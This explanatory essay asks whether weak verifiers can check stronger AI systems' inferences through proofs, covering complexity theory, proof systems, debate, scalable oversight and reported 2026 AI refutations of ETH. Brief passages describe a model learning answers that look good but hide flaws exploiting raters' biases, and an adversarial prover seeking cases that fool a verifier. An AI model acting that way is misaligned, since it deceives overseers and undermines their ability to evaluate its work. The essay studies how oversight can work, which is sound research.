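# Whether weak verifiers can check AI systems' logical inferences through short proofs

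## What does it mean to check a stronger reasoner's inference by a short proof?

A proof is a finite list of steps from premises to a conclusion, where a fixed rule allows each step. Finding a proof can take years, or require a search too large for any computer. Checking a written proof is usually far easier, and a person or program that could never have found the proof can often check it. Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much time and memory problems require, have studied this gap since the 1970s. The gap now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems reach conclusions that the people relying on them cannot work out themselves. If such a system supplies a proof with its conclusion, people may be able to check the inference without matching the system's ability or trusting it.

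Complexity theorists call the two parties the prover and the verifier. The prover is more capable but doesn't have to be trusted. It makes a claim and supplies the evidence. The verifier is trusted but limited, and it decides whether to accept the claim. It may be a person, a small program or a weaker AI model.

To check an inference is to check that its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are all true. In the exact version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, every model of the premises (every way of interpreting them that makes them true) is also a model of the conclusion. The conclusion may still be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* notes, because the premises may be false. On a rival account, which the Internet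 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* covers, a conclusion follows if one can derive it from the premises in a correct system of rules. The difference matters in practice because the first account concerns every possible case, and there may be far too many for a verifier to inspect, whereas a derivation is one list of steps.

### An inference checked in three steps

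Suppose the verifier accepts three premises about a meeting. Ann or Bob attended, perhaps both. If Bob attended, so did Ann. If Ann attended, so did Bob. The prover claims that both attended.

If x stands for "Ann attended" and y for "Bob attended", the premises become (x or y), (x or not y) and (not x or y). Each of these is a clause, which consists of variables or their negations joined by "or". The prover argues by refutation, adding the denial of the conclusion to the premises and showing that they cannot all be true together. The conclusion is that both attended, so its denial is (not x or not y), which brings the number of clauses to refute to four.

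The proof uses a single rule, resolution. The rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation, removes that pair, and joins whatever is left with "or". This is safe because, given (A or v) and (B or not v), B must hold if v is true and A must hold if v is false, so (A or B) holds either way.

| Line | Clause | Origin | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
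| 1 | x or y | premise | compares it with the stated premise |
| 2 | x or not y | premise | compares it with the stated premise |
| 3 | not x or y | premise | compares it with the stated premise |
| 4 | not x or not y | denial of the conclusion | compares it with the claim |
| 5 | x | lines 1 and 2 | strikes y against not y, merges the two copies of x |
| 6 | not x | lines 3 and 4 | strikes y against not y, merges the two copies of not x |
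| 7 | (empty) | lines 5 and 6 | strikes x against not x, finds nothing left |

A clause is true when at least one of its parts is true. An empty clause has no parts, so it cannot be true. The four clauses therefore cannot all be true, so whenever the three premises are true, both people attended.

The verifier does not need to know how the prover found these steps. The check is the same whether the prover tried every combination, guessed, copied the proof from a book or set out to deceive. Suppose the prover takes lines 1 and 4, strikes x against not x and y against not y in one step, and announces the empty clause. The verifier rejects the step because resolution permits striking only one pair at a time. Striking the x pair leaves (y or not y), which is true whoever came to the meeting. The rejection is correct because lines 1 and 4 are compatible, since both are true if exactly one of the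 two people came.

With two variables, the verifier could have checked all four cases without the prover and found that each violates one of the four clauses. With 300 variables, there are about 2 × 10^90 cases, too many to check, but checking a thousand-line refutation would still take only a thousand small comparisons like those in the table.

A useful checking procedure is both sound and complete. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims, either always or with a stated probability. Completeness means that an honest prover can get every true claim accepted. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Resolution has both as a method of refuting clauses. But completeness only guarantees that a proof exists, and doesn't limit its length or provide a way to find it. A faulty proof also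 doesn't show that the claim is false, because a prover can argue badly for something true.

A sound check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises as written. In the meeting example, suppose whoever supplied the first premise meant "Ann or Bob, but not both". The premises would then contradict each other, and every conclusion follows from contradictory premises, including the conclusion that nobody came. The seven lines would still pass, because the verifier compares symbols and has no access to what the speaker meant. A correct proof therefore doesn't show that the statement proved is the one somebody meant. It also doesn't show that the prover deserves trust, and it is no evidence that the prover's next claim, offered without proof, will be correct.

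### Four kinds of question about formulas

Complexity theory classifies questions by the resources needed to answer them. The usual dividing line is polynomial growth, meaning that the work stays below some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Four classes matter here, and a question about logical formulas illustrates each.

P contains the questions that a computer can answer on its own in polynomial time. One example is whether a formula is true given a value for every variable, which the computer answers by substituting the values and evaluating the formula.

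NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a verifier can check in polynomial time. One example is whether any choice of values for a formula's variables makes the formula true. The prover sends the values, and the verifier substitutes them into the formula and checks that it comes out true. Without the prover, every known method of answering the question requires an enormous search in the worst case.

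coNP is the mirror image. "Is this formula true for every choice of values?" has easy evidence for a "no", namely a single choice that fails. A "yes" is a statement about all choices at once and has no such obvious evidence. Logical consequence between formulas like those about Ann and Bob is a coNP question, since it asks whether every case that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. A resolution refutation is one form that evidence for "yes" can take. Whether some proof system offers polynomially short evidence for every "yes" is the same question as whether NP equals coNP, as Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979, and it remains open.

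PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One such question involves a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of the formula, one trying to make it true and the other trying to make it false. The question is whether the player trying to make it true can win whatever the other does. Writing out a full winning strategy means listing a reply to every possible sequence of opposing moves, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of variables.

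Every question in P is also in NP and in coNP, and every question in either of those is in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that all four classes differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

Some computations contain steps that no formula captures. Complexity theorists model such a step as an oracle, which a program can query for an answer but whose workings it cannot inspect. Database lookups can serve as oracles, as can human judgements, such as whether a summary is fair. A verifier can check how a prover combined an oracle's answers, and can repeat a query if it has access to the oracle, but it has no derivation of the answer to check.

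### Three senses of "short"

People who say that a claim has a short proof may mean different things, and confusing these meanings leads to faulty arguments about oversight.

In the technical sense, a short proof is one whose length stays below a polynomial in the length of the claim. This describes how proofs grow across a family of claims, and the proof of a single claim may still be too long for a person to read. If proofs grow as the cube of the claim's length, a claim of 10,000 symbols may need a proof of 10^12 symbols, which would take about 1,900 years to read at a thousand symbols a minute without a break.

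In the everyday sense, a proof is short if a particular person can read it in the time available. Proofs can also be short in this sense but long in the technical sense. If proofs double in length with every hundred symbols added to the claim, their length grows exponentially, so they count as long in theory. But if the pattern starts from a single line, the proof of a 500-symbol claim is only 32 lines long.

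The remaining sense concerns how much of the evidence the verifier has to look at. A proof prepared for spot checks may be too long for anyone to read and still count as short, if reading a few places is enough to expose an error with high probability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras aim for this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In debate, two provers argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and the paper designs versions that call on human judgement a constant number of times, however long the underlying computation runs. Ordinary proofs do not allow this, because a single bad step is enough to invalidate the proof and a small sample will probably miss it. If a hundred-line proof has one bad step, a reader who picks five lines at random has a 5% chance of finding it. So spot checks can be unreliable even for a ten-page argument that is easy to read.

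### Is evaluating easier than generating?

Developers rely heavily on human judgement to train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad. Jan Leike discusses this limit in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He co-led the team at the AI company OpenAI that worked on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, until 2024. As AI improves, he says, it can attempt harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where AI can attempt tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

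*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that if the evaluator does not check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but contain systematic flaws that exploit the evaluator's biases. Scalable oversight is the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks too hard for people to evaluate. The paper draws an analogy to complexity theory, treating people as verifiers limited to polynomial time and models as provers with unlimited computation. In this analogy, a model that learns by imitating human solutions can handle only questions in P, because a person had to solve each one first. A model that learns from human ratings of its own answers can reach NP and coNP, because the person only has to check. Debate extends the analogy to PSPACE. The analogy has limited practical use because human raters get tired and have little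 time, and a proof of polynomial length can still be too long for them to check.

Using a weak verifier to check a stronger reasoner rests on the hope that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains" and gives it as one of five reasons for optimism. If it holds, people can hand alignment research to AI systems and spend their own effort on judging the results. He supports the principle with the belief that P and NP differ and with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build.

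Leike's most quantitative case is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes upwards of a thousand hours, and reviewing it takes about twelve. In an experiment with duplicate committees, the two agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. They would have agreed on about 62% of papers if each had accepted a quarter at random, which is roughly the conference's acceptance rate. Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness, since two committees can miss the same error. Still, reviewing provides some signal for about a hundredth of the effort of writing, and Leike's argument relies on that.

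He acknowledges exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is a signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that scrambled data encodes one. He also allows that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. For example, if reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. But his argument that people can evaluate alignment research is hard to dismiss: if they cannot, then a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone either.

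John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the principle owes its appeal to a selection effect. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the lesson of P and NP is only that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy. His counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Anyone can write such a program, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

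Commenters under the post replied that this gets the task wrong, because a verifier doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. A verifier who cannot see that a program halts can ask for a plainer one or for a proof, and "verify" in the theory of NP means checking a supplied proof. This seems right as a point about proofs. Wentworth answers that sending back doubtful cases offers little protection against an adversary, who will look for cases that seem clear to the verifier but are not. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem.

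The exchange then turned to software. One commenter argued that a security hole may be very hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, so one AI system can search for flaws in another's work while people judge the findings. Another objected that confirming flaws, however many, never gives people a reason to believe that none remain. This is the gap between NP and coNP again, since one can show that a flaw exists by pointing to it, but the claim that there are no flaws covers everything that might be wrong. Somebody about to rely on the code wants to know whether that second claim is true.

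Wentworth's doubts go beyond computation. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which compares his views with those of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, he writes that most goods in his house are probably worse than they need to be, in ways he never thought to check when he bought them. He expects alignment work delegated to AI to disappoint in the same way. In the discussion below the post, he imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. He says he could not check it because he does not understand his values well enough to tell right assumptions about them from wrong ones. A commenter agreed that the refrigerator question is not in NP, but argued that this is because it isn't a formal problem at all, so complexity classes have little bearing on it. That seems correct, but it doesn't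 resolve Wentworth's worry, because every step of such a proof could be valid and its premises still wrong, as with the two readings of "or" at the meeting.

Leike and Wentworth disagree less than their titles suggest. Leike grants that the principle has exceptions, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours he claims it only "for a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. Wentworth gives almost no credence to the view that verification is generally easy, yet he thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI. They disagree about how much of the work that people want from strong AI systems comes with evidence a weaker party can check, and the answer may well differ from task to task. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that it does differ within alignment research, some parts of which seem easier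 to evaluate than others. Experience has not settled the matter. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike says that the field is still working "on easy mode" because current models "aren't really superhuman yet", and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than their overseers.

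## How much harder is it to find a logical consequence than to check a proof of it?

The answer depends on how much the language of the premises can express. In every logic below, checking a proof takes about the same amount of computation, which grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. Finding out whether a conclusion follows takes only slightly more computation in the simplest of these logics, but in the most expressive, no procedure can do it for every claim.

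### Horn clauses

The simplest case consists of plain facts and rules such as "if a and b, then c". Written as clauses, these contain at most one unnegated variable, and logicians call them Horn clauses. For example, "If Bob attended, so did Ann" is a Horn clause, but "Ann or Bob attended" is not, because it leaves open which of the two came.

To find what follows, a computer marks every fact, then keeps marking the conclusion of any rule whose conditions are all marked, until nothing changes. Suppose the facts are a and b, and the rules are "if a and b, then c", "if c, then d" and "if d and e, then f". The computer marks a and b, then c, then d, and stops. So d follows from the premises, but f doesn't. Making the marked variables true and the others false gives a counterexample, because every premise then holds and f is false.

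Every pass through the rules except the last marks at least one new variable, so 300 variables and 1,000 rules require at most about 300,000 rule inspections. Better bookkeeping makes the work proportional to the total length of the rules. The marked variables, listed in order, also form a proof, so a verifier working with Horn clauses has little need for a prover.

### Propositional and quantified formulas

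The marking procedure breaks down once the premises include clauses like "Ann or Bob attended", since the computer cannot tell which part to mark. Consequence between arbitrary formulas of this kind, called propositional formulas, is coNP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other question in coNP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved the matching result for NP, which implies that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning false for every choice of values. Two lines connect that question with consequence:

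- A formula F is unsatisfiable exactly when "x and not x" follows from F.
- A conclusion C follows from premises P exactly when "P and not C" is unsatisfiable.

The first line holds because no case makes "x and not x" true, so that formula follows from F only if no case makes F true. Deciding consequence is therefore at least as hard as deciding unsatisfiability, and by the second line it is no harder.

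Quantified Boolean formulas put "for every" or "there is" in front of each variable. The formula "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true" is true, since y can be the opposite of x. The formula "there is a y such that for every x exactly one of them is true" is false, because y must be chosen before x. Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. A computer can try both values of each variable in turn and remember only the branch it is on, so a formula with 100 variables needs little memory, but the computer may have to check up to 2^100 branches. The obvious evidence that a formula is true is a winning strategy in the game described earlier, and with 50 "for every" variables the strategy may have to cover 2^50 sequences of opposing moves.

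### First-order logic

First-order logic describes objects and the relations between them, as in "every file has an owner". The possible cases now include infinite collections of objects, so nobody can go through them all. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every first-order consequence still has a finite proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide, for every claim, whether it follows from its premises.

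These results are compatible because a computer can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. If the conclusion follows, the computer will eventually find a proof. If it doesn't, the search may run forever, and the computer has no general way to rule out a proof later in the list.

No computable function of a claim's length, not even a tower of a thousand exponentials, limits the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were such a function f, so that every consequence of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A computer could work out f(n), write down every string of symbols up to that length, and check whether any of them proves the claim. The list is finite, so the check would end, and if no string passed, the claim would not follow. This procedure would decide first-order consequence, but Church and Turing proved that no algorithm can.

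Wentworth's example of programs that halt has the same problem. One can write a program's instructions as first-order premises from which "the program halts" follows if and only if it does halt. A prover can show that a program halts by supplying the record of its run, but the verifier cannot know beforehand how long that record will be.

### Searching every case against reading a proof

The table compares trying every case of a propositional formula with checking a million-line resolution proof. A resolution step involves three clauses of at most n parts each, so checking it takes about 3n symbol comparisons.

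| | 50 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to try | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Time at a billion cases a second | 13 days | 40 trillion years |
| Comparisons to check a million-line proof | 1.5 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^8 |
| Time at a billion comparisons a second | 0.15 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The comparison favors checking because it assumes that someone already has a million-line proof and that searching means trying every case, which good algorithms don't do. Much of the theory concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values satisfies a list of clauses with at most three variables each. Before October 2026, the best methods with proved guarantees took about 1.31^n steps for n variables. Ignoring smaller factors, 100 variables would take about nine minutes at a billion steps a second, while 1,000 variables would take about 10^117 steps, which is infeasible.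 Decades of work had lowered the base of the exponential, but the exponent still grew in proportion to n.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which conjectures that for some constant c greater than zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps, up to a polynomial factor. The constant could be tiny, so ETH allows algorithms that skip nearly all the truth assignments. But it rules out any algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n.

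ETH implies that P differs from NP and is a much stronger claim. It also bears directly on logical consequence, since a prover shows that a conclusion follows by refuting a list of clauses. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model of theirs had refuted ETH. Both models had found their algorithms ten days earlier, on the same day. Each algorithm counts the satisfying choices of values, which also settles whether there are any, in time

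2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The O hides a constant factor. If we call it C, the exponent is n multiplied by C log log n / √(log n). This multiplier shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c chosen for ETH, but it does so very slowly. With C equal to 1 and natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100.

Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's two methods in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. Counting a formula's solutions is much easier if the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables split into two separate halves, a computer can count the solutions for each half in 2^50 trials and multiply the results. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the method alters the formula using an adjustable number T. Setting T = 0 gives the original formula, and certain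 other values give formulas that split, apart from a few links that the algorithm handles separately. The count is a polynomial in T, so if the computer knows enough about the polynomial at the values where the formula splits, it can calculate the count at T = 0.

The two clauses in their small example can be written as (x or y) and (y or z). Five of the eight choices of values satisfy both. We replace y, in the second clause only, with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz. We then score each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, use a polynomial to extend the scores to fractional values, multiply the two scores for each choice, and add the products over all eight choices. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause becomes (z or z), so the two clauses no longer share a variable and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope is −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the correct count.

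The slope is hard to calculate because it again involves variables from both parts. Larger formulas require many such rates of change, and most of OpenAI's proof is about limiting the computation they require, the size of the parts and the number of remaining links, all at the same time. This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above, which OpenAI reaches by combining small tables of numbers along a network.

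Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes it as a recursion that merges groups of nodes. Each level squares the number of nodes, which doubles its logarithm, and divides the complexity exponent (measured per bit of data on the network's links) by the square root of two. This produces the square root of a logarithm in the final bound.

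### How large a formula must be before the bound helps

OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant C, so Dias and Lima calculated, for several possible values, how many variables a formula needs before the general bound beats trying all 2^n cases. It needs more than 10^32 variables if C is 2, about 10^126 if C is 3 (the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms), and 10^3517 if C is 10.

They then traced the actual constants through the network proof, assuming it was correct. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every case only when the variables and clauses together number more than 2^(10^9), which has a billion digits in binary.

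Majdoddin compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier algorithms, which is a harder test. With one clause per variable, its proved bound is better than theirs only beyond about 2^33,858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lower this threshold to 2^420, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, the improved estimate of the threshold is 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm of the same general design, however it is tuned, can beat the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Majdoddin wrote the paper with Anthropic's Claude models, which is a reason to want its numbers confirmed. A separate calculation by another researcher, Tulsyan, reproduces the 2^33,858 figure.

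These thresholds are what the proofs guarantee, and someone may find a better algorithm. But so far, the new results don't help anyone decide whether one statement follows from others in cases they couldn't decide before.

### The hypotheses proposed instead

Researchers who had relied on ETH needed a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms do not contradict. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. If SH is true, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, so a running time of 2^(n^0.99) would refute it. The new algorithms do not refute SH, because they divide the exponent by only roughly the square root of log n, and any fixed power of n, even n^0.01, eventually outgrows that. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is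 equivalent to a hypothesis about 3-SAT that others had begun to call Weak ETH.

Most of the old results still hold in slightly weaker form when SH replaces ETH. For planar 3-SAT, a version whose formulas can be drawn as networks without crossing lines, ETH excludes running times of 2^(o(√n)), meaning any exponent that grows more slowly than √n. SH excludes 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1/2, such as 0.49. SH cannot separate running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, and some earlier theorems depended on such differences.

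Stefan Szeider has proposed a further hypothesis, about cliques, to recover those theorems. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, instead uses an older assumption, also about cliques, and explains how the various hypotheses are related.

| Hypothesis | What no algorithm can do if it is true | Position if the new results are correct |
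|---|---|---|
| ETH | solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, for some particular c above zero | false |
| SH, equivalent to Weak ETH | solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero | open |
| k × k Clique Hypothesis | find a clique with one point from each row of a k × k grid in 2^o(k log k) steps | open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | find a clique of k points among n in F(k) × n^a steps, with the same power a for every k | open |

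ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], and so does the k × k Clique Hypothesis. Molter re-proves several old lower bounds assuming only FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation of ETH removes one reason to believe that assumption, but it is not evidence that FPT = W[1].

### P versus NP, and the standing of the review

Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false, whereas Molter adds "if the reported bounds hold". Molter's caution fits, because the human review is unfinished. OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to Novaknown, by 28 November 2026 the three had issued no verdict and set no date for one, though they had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year. Anthropic had appointed no outside reviewers. Impagliazzo told *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain". Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, had not verified the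 proof but thought it safe to assume that ETH is false. On the same day John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation, which may be easier for people to check. Two separate algorithms, each with a machine-checked proof, make it likely that ETH is false, but no expert review has yet confirmed this.

Even if the refutation stands, P versus NP remains open, since the new running time still grows faster than every polynomial. NP versus coNP also remains open, because it concerns the length of evidence rather than the time needed to find it. Anyone who accepts that one of the new algorithms is correct can treat the record of its run on an unsatisfiable formula as checkable evidence. Every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula would then have evidence of subexponential length, which is still far longer than a short proof in the technical sense. The undecidability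 of first-order consequence is a theorem, so no future algorithm can overturn it.

For propositional logic, by contrast, the gap between finding and checking is a conjecture. ETH was a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and some experts never accepted it, so its fall doesn't make P = NP likely. Williams, for example, had doubted ETH publicly for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). But both conjectures were supported partly by the fact that capable people had looked for faster algorithms for decades without finding them. That evidence is weaker now that AI systems may have found, apparently within days, an algorithm that people had missed for 27 years. Leike's appeal to P ≠ NP in support of easy evaluation relies on the same kind of evidence.

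If finding proofs turned out to be as easy as checking them, a valid proof would still be valid, and the verifier could do more of the work without a prover. Cryptography is more vulnerable because its security depends on certain problems being hard. The Block's *'Big comms failure'* (2026) reported that in early December 2026 Anthropic published a draft quantum algorithm against some of the structured lattice problems behind new American encryption standards. Some methods of checking long computations rely on cryptographic assumptions to stop the prover from cheating, and these methods would no longer be sound if those assumptions failed.

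## Does every true consequence have a short proof?

A weak verifier can only use a proof that is short enough for it to check. In first-order logic, there is no computable limit on the length of the shortest proof. In propositional logic, the limit is exponential, because a table of all 2^n cases for n variables is itself a proof. Nobody knows whether every propositional consequence also has a proof of polynomial length. For some families of claims, the length of the shortest proof depends heavily on which rules the verifier accepts.

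### Proof systems and the NP = coNP theorem

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, gave the definition that researchers still use. It concerns tautologies, which are formulas that are true for every choice of values. This covers logical consequence, since C follows from P exactly when "if P then C" is a tautology. A propositional proof system is a function f that takes any string of symbols and returns a tautology, and that meets two conditions:

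- A computer can calculate f in polynomial time.
- For every tautology A there is at least one string w with f(w) = A.

Any such w counts as a proof of A. A textbook set of rules fits this definition if f reads w as a list of lines and checks each one. If every line passes, f returns the last line. Otherwise, it returns some fixed tautology such as "x or not x", so a faulty proof proves only that tautology. Soundness holds because f returns only tautologies, and the second condition is completeness. The time limit keeps checking easy relative to the length of the proof, but the proof may be far longer than the formula.

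The definition doesn't require a proof to consist of logical steps. A proof can also be algebraic, as Krajíček explains in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*. The clause (p or not q or r) becomes the equation (1 − p)q(1 − r) = 0, and equations like p² − p = 0 force each variable to be 0 or 1. A refutation is then a calculation that derives 1 = 0 from these equations. A whole mathematical theory can also serve as a proof system, where a proof of A is a proof within the theory that A is a tautology.

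A proof system is polynomially bounded if, for some polynomial p, every tautology of length n has a proof of length at most p(n). Cook and Reckhow proved that a polynomially bounded proof system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

Suppose first that such a system exists. Every tautology then has a short proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time, so the tautology question is in NP. Every other coNP question translates into it in polynomial time, so every coNP question is in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" in any NP question gives a coNP question, which must also be in NP. The original question is therefore in coNP as well, so NP and coNP are equal.

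Suppose instead that NP = coNP. The tautology problem is in coNP, so it is also in NP. This means that a single polynomial-time program accepts some evidence of polynomial length for every tautology, and accepts none for any other formula. Let f take a formula and a piece of evidence, and return the formula if the program accepts and "x or not x" otherwise. Then f is a polynomially bounded proof system.

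Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system is polynomially bounded. Proving that no proof system at all is polynomially bounded would separate NP from coNP, and therefore P from NP. Such a proof seems far out of reach, so researchers study one system at a time and look for tautologies that have only long proofs in it.

### The pigeonhole principle

Their favorite test case is the pigeonhole principle. If three pigeons sit in two holes, at least two of them must share a hole. To state this in clauses, let p12 stand for "pigeon 1 is in hole 2", and so on. The clauses below describe three pigeons in two holes with no sharing, so they cannot all be true.

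| Clauses | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (p11 or p12), (p21 or p22), (p31 or p32) | every pigeon is in a hole |
| (not p11 or not p21), (not p11 or not p31), (not p21 or not p31) | no two pigeons share hole 1 |
| (not p12 or not p22), (not p12 or not p32), (not p22 or not p32) | no two pigeons share hole 2 |

Resolution can refute them in ten steps. From (p21 or p22) and (not p11 or not p21) it gives (not p11 or p22), so if pigeon 1 is in hole 1, pigeon 2 is in hole 2. It likewise gives (not p11 or p32) for pigeon 3. Since pigeons 2 and 3 cannot share hole 2, two more steps give (not p11). Four similar steps give (not p12), and the last two steps combine both results with (p11 or p12) to reach the empty clause.

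With n pigeons and n − 1 holes, there are n(n − 1) variables and n + n(n − 1)²/2 clauses, or about half a million clauses for 101 pigeons. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution refutations of these clauses grow exponentially with n. A person would count the pigeons and the holes. But every line of a resolution proof is a list of alternatives about particular pigeons in particular holes, and no short list of that kind expresses "these holes have room for at most so many pigeons", so the refutation has to work through the combinations.

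Frege systems allow any propositional formula as a line of a proof. They have a finite set of rules, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B", and can derive every propositional consequence. Cook and Reckhow used one to write out an inductive proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose n pigeons sit in n − 1 holes without sharing. Removing the last pigeon, and moving any other pigeon in the last hole to the hole it vacated, leaves n − 1 pigeons in n − 2 holes, still without sharing. Repeating this step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole without sharing, which is impossible.

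For three pigeons, the statement that pigeon 1 is in hole 1 after the move is (p11 or (p12 and p31)). The proof takes only about n^4 lines. But each round replaces every variable with a formula that contains three variables, so the formulas triple in length. After 100 rounds, the longest contain around 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, variables.

Cook and Reckhow avoided this growth by allowing abbreviations. An extended Frege system adds one rule, which lets the prover introduce a new variable to stand for a formula. This reduces the length of the pigeonhole proof to about n^5. Mathematicians shorten proofs in the same way when they define a term instead of spelling it out each time.

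Short proofs of this principle turned out not to need the abbreviations. In 1987 Samuel Buss found polynomial-length proofs in ordinary Frege systems, using formulas that express counting. So the principle has fairly short proofs in Frege systems, although its resolution proofs are all exponentially long. A computer can check both kinds mechanically, so a verifier that accepts only resolution rules out short proofs it could easily have checked.

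The choice among Frege systems matters much less. When two systems use the same connectives, each rule of one has a fixed derivation in the other, and replacing every use of the rule with that derivation lengthens a proof by at most a constant factor. Cook and Reckhow showed that translating proofs between Frege systems and natural deduction, in which one can make an assumption and later discharge it, lengthens them at most polynomially.

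### The missing lower bound for Frege systems

Nobody has found a family of tautologies whose Frege proofs must grow faster than every polynomial. Such lower bounds are known only for restricted versions of Frege systems. In the 1980s, Miklós Ajtai proved one for tautologies expressing the pigeonhole principle, in systems whose formulas have a fixed number of alternating layers of "and" and "or". Others later raised his bound to an exponential one.

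The next version also lets formulas test whether the number of true inputs leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. Attempts to prove lower bounds on proof length for this version failed for decades. Conneryd (2026), in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates*, proved a superpolynomial lower bound for formulas with two layers. According to the paper's disclosure, two AI models, ChatGPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT-6.1 Sol, mainly conceived the proofs after suggestions from Conneryd, who checked and revised them. When the paper appeared on 30 October 2026, the method did not yet work for systems with more layers, and an unrestricted Frege system is stronger than any of these.

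No one has ruled out that every tautology has a short Frege proof. Krajíček reports that most researchers think it unlikely that any polynomially bounded proof system exists, but this is a judgment with the same kind of support as the belief that P differs from NP.

A verifier may have to choose its rules before it sees the claims. It would lose little by choosing an optimal proof system, meaning one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. But Krajíček thinks that most likely no optimal system exists. In that case, whatever rules the verifier chooses, some family of tautologies will have far shorter proofs under different rules.

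### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

For theories about numbers or sets, a new axiom can shorten proofs even more. Gödel announced in 1936 that some theorems the old theory could already prove have much shorter proofs in a stronger theory. No computable function limits the saving. For example, some theorem has a proof of some length k in the new theory, but its shortest proof in the old theory is longer than 2^(2^k).

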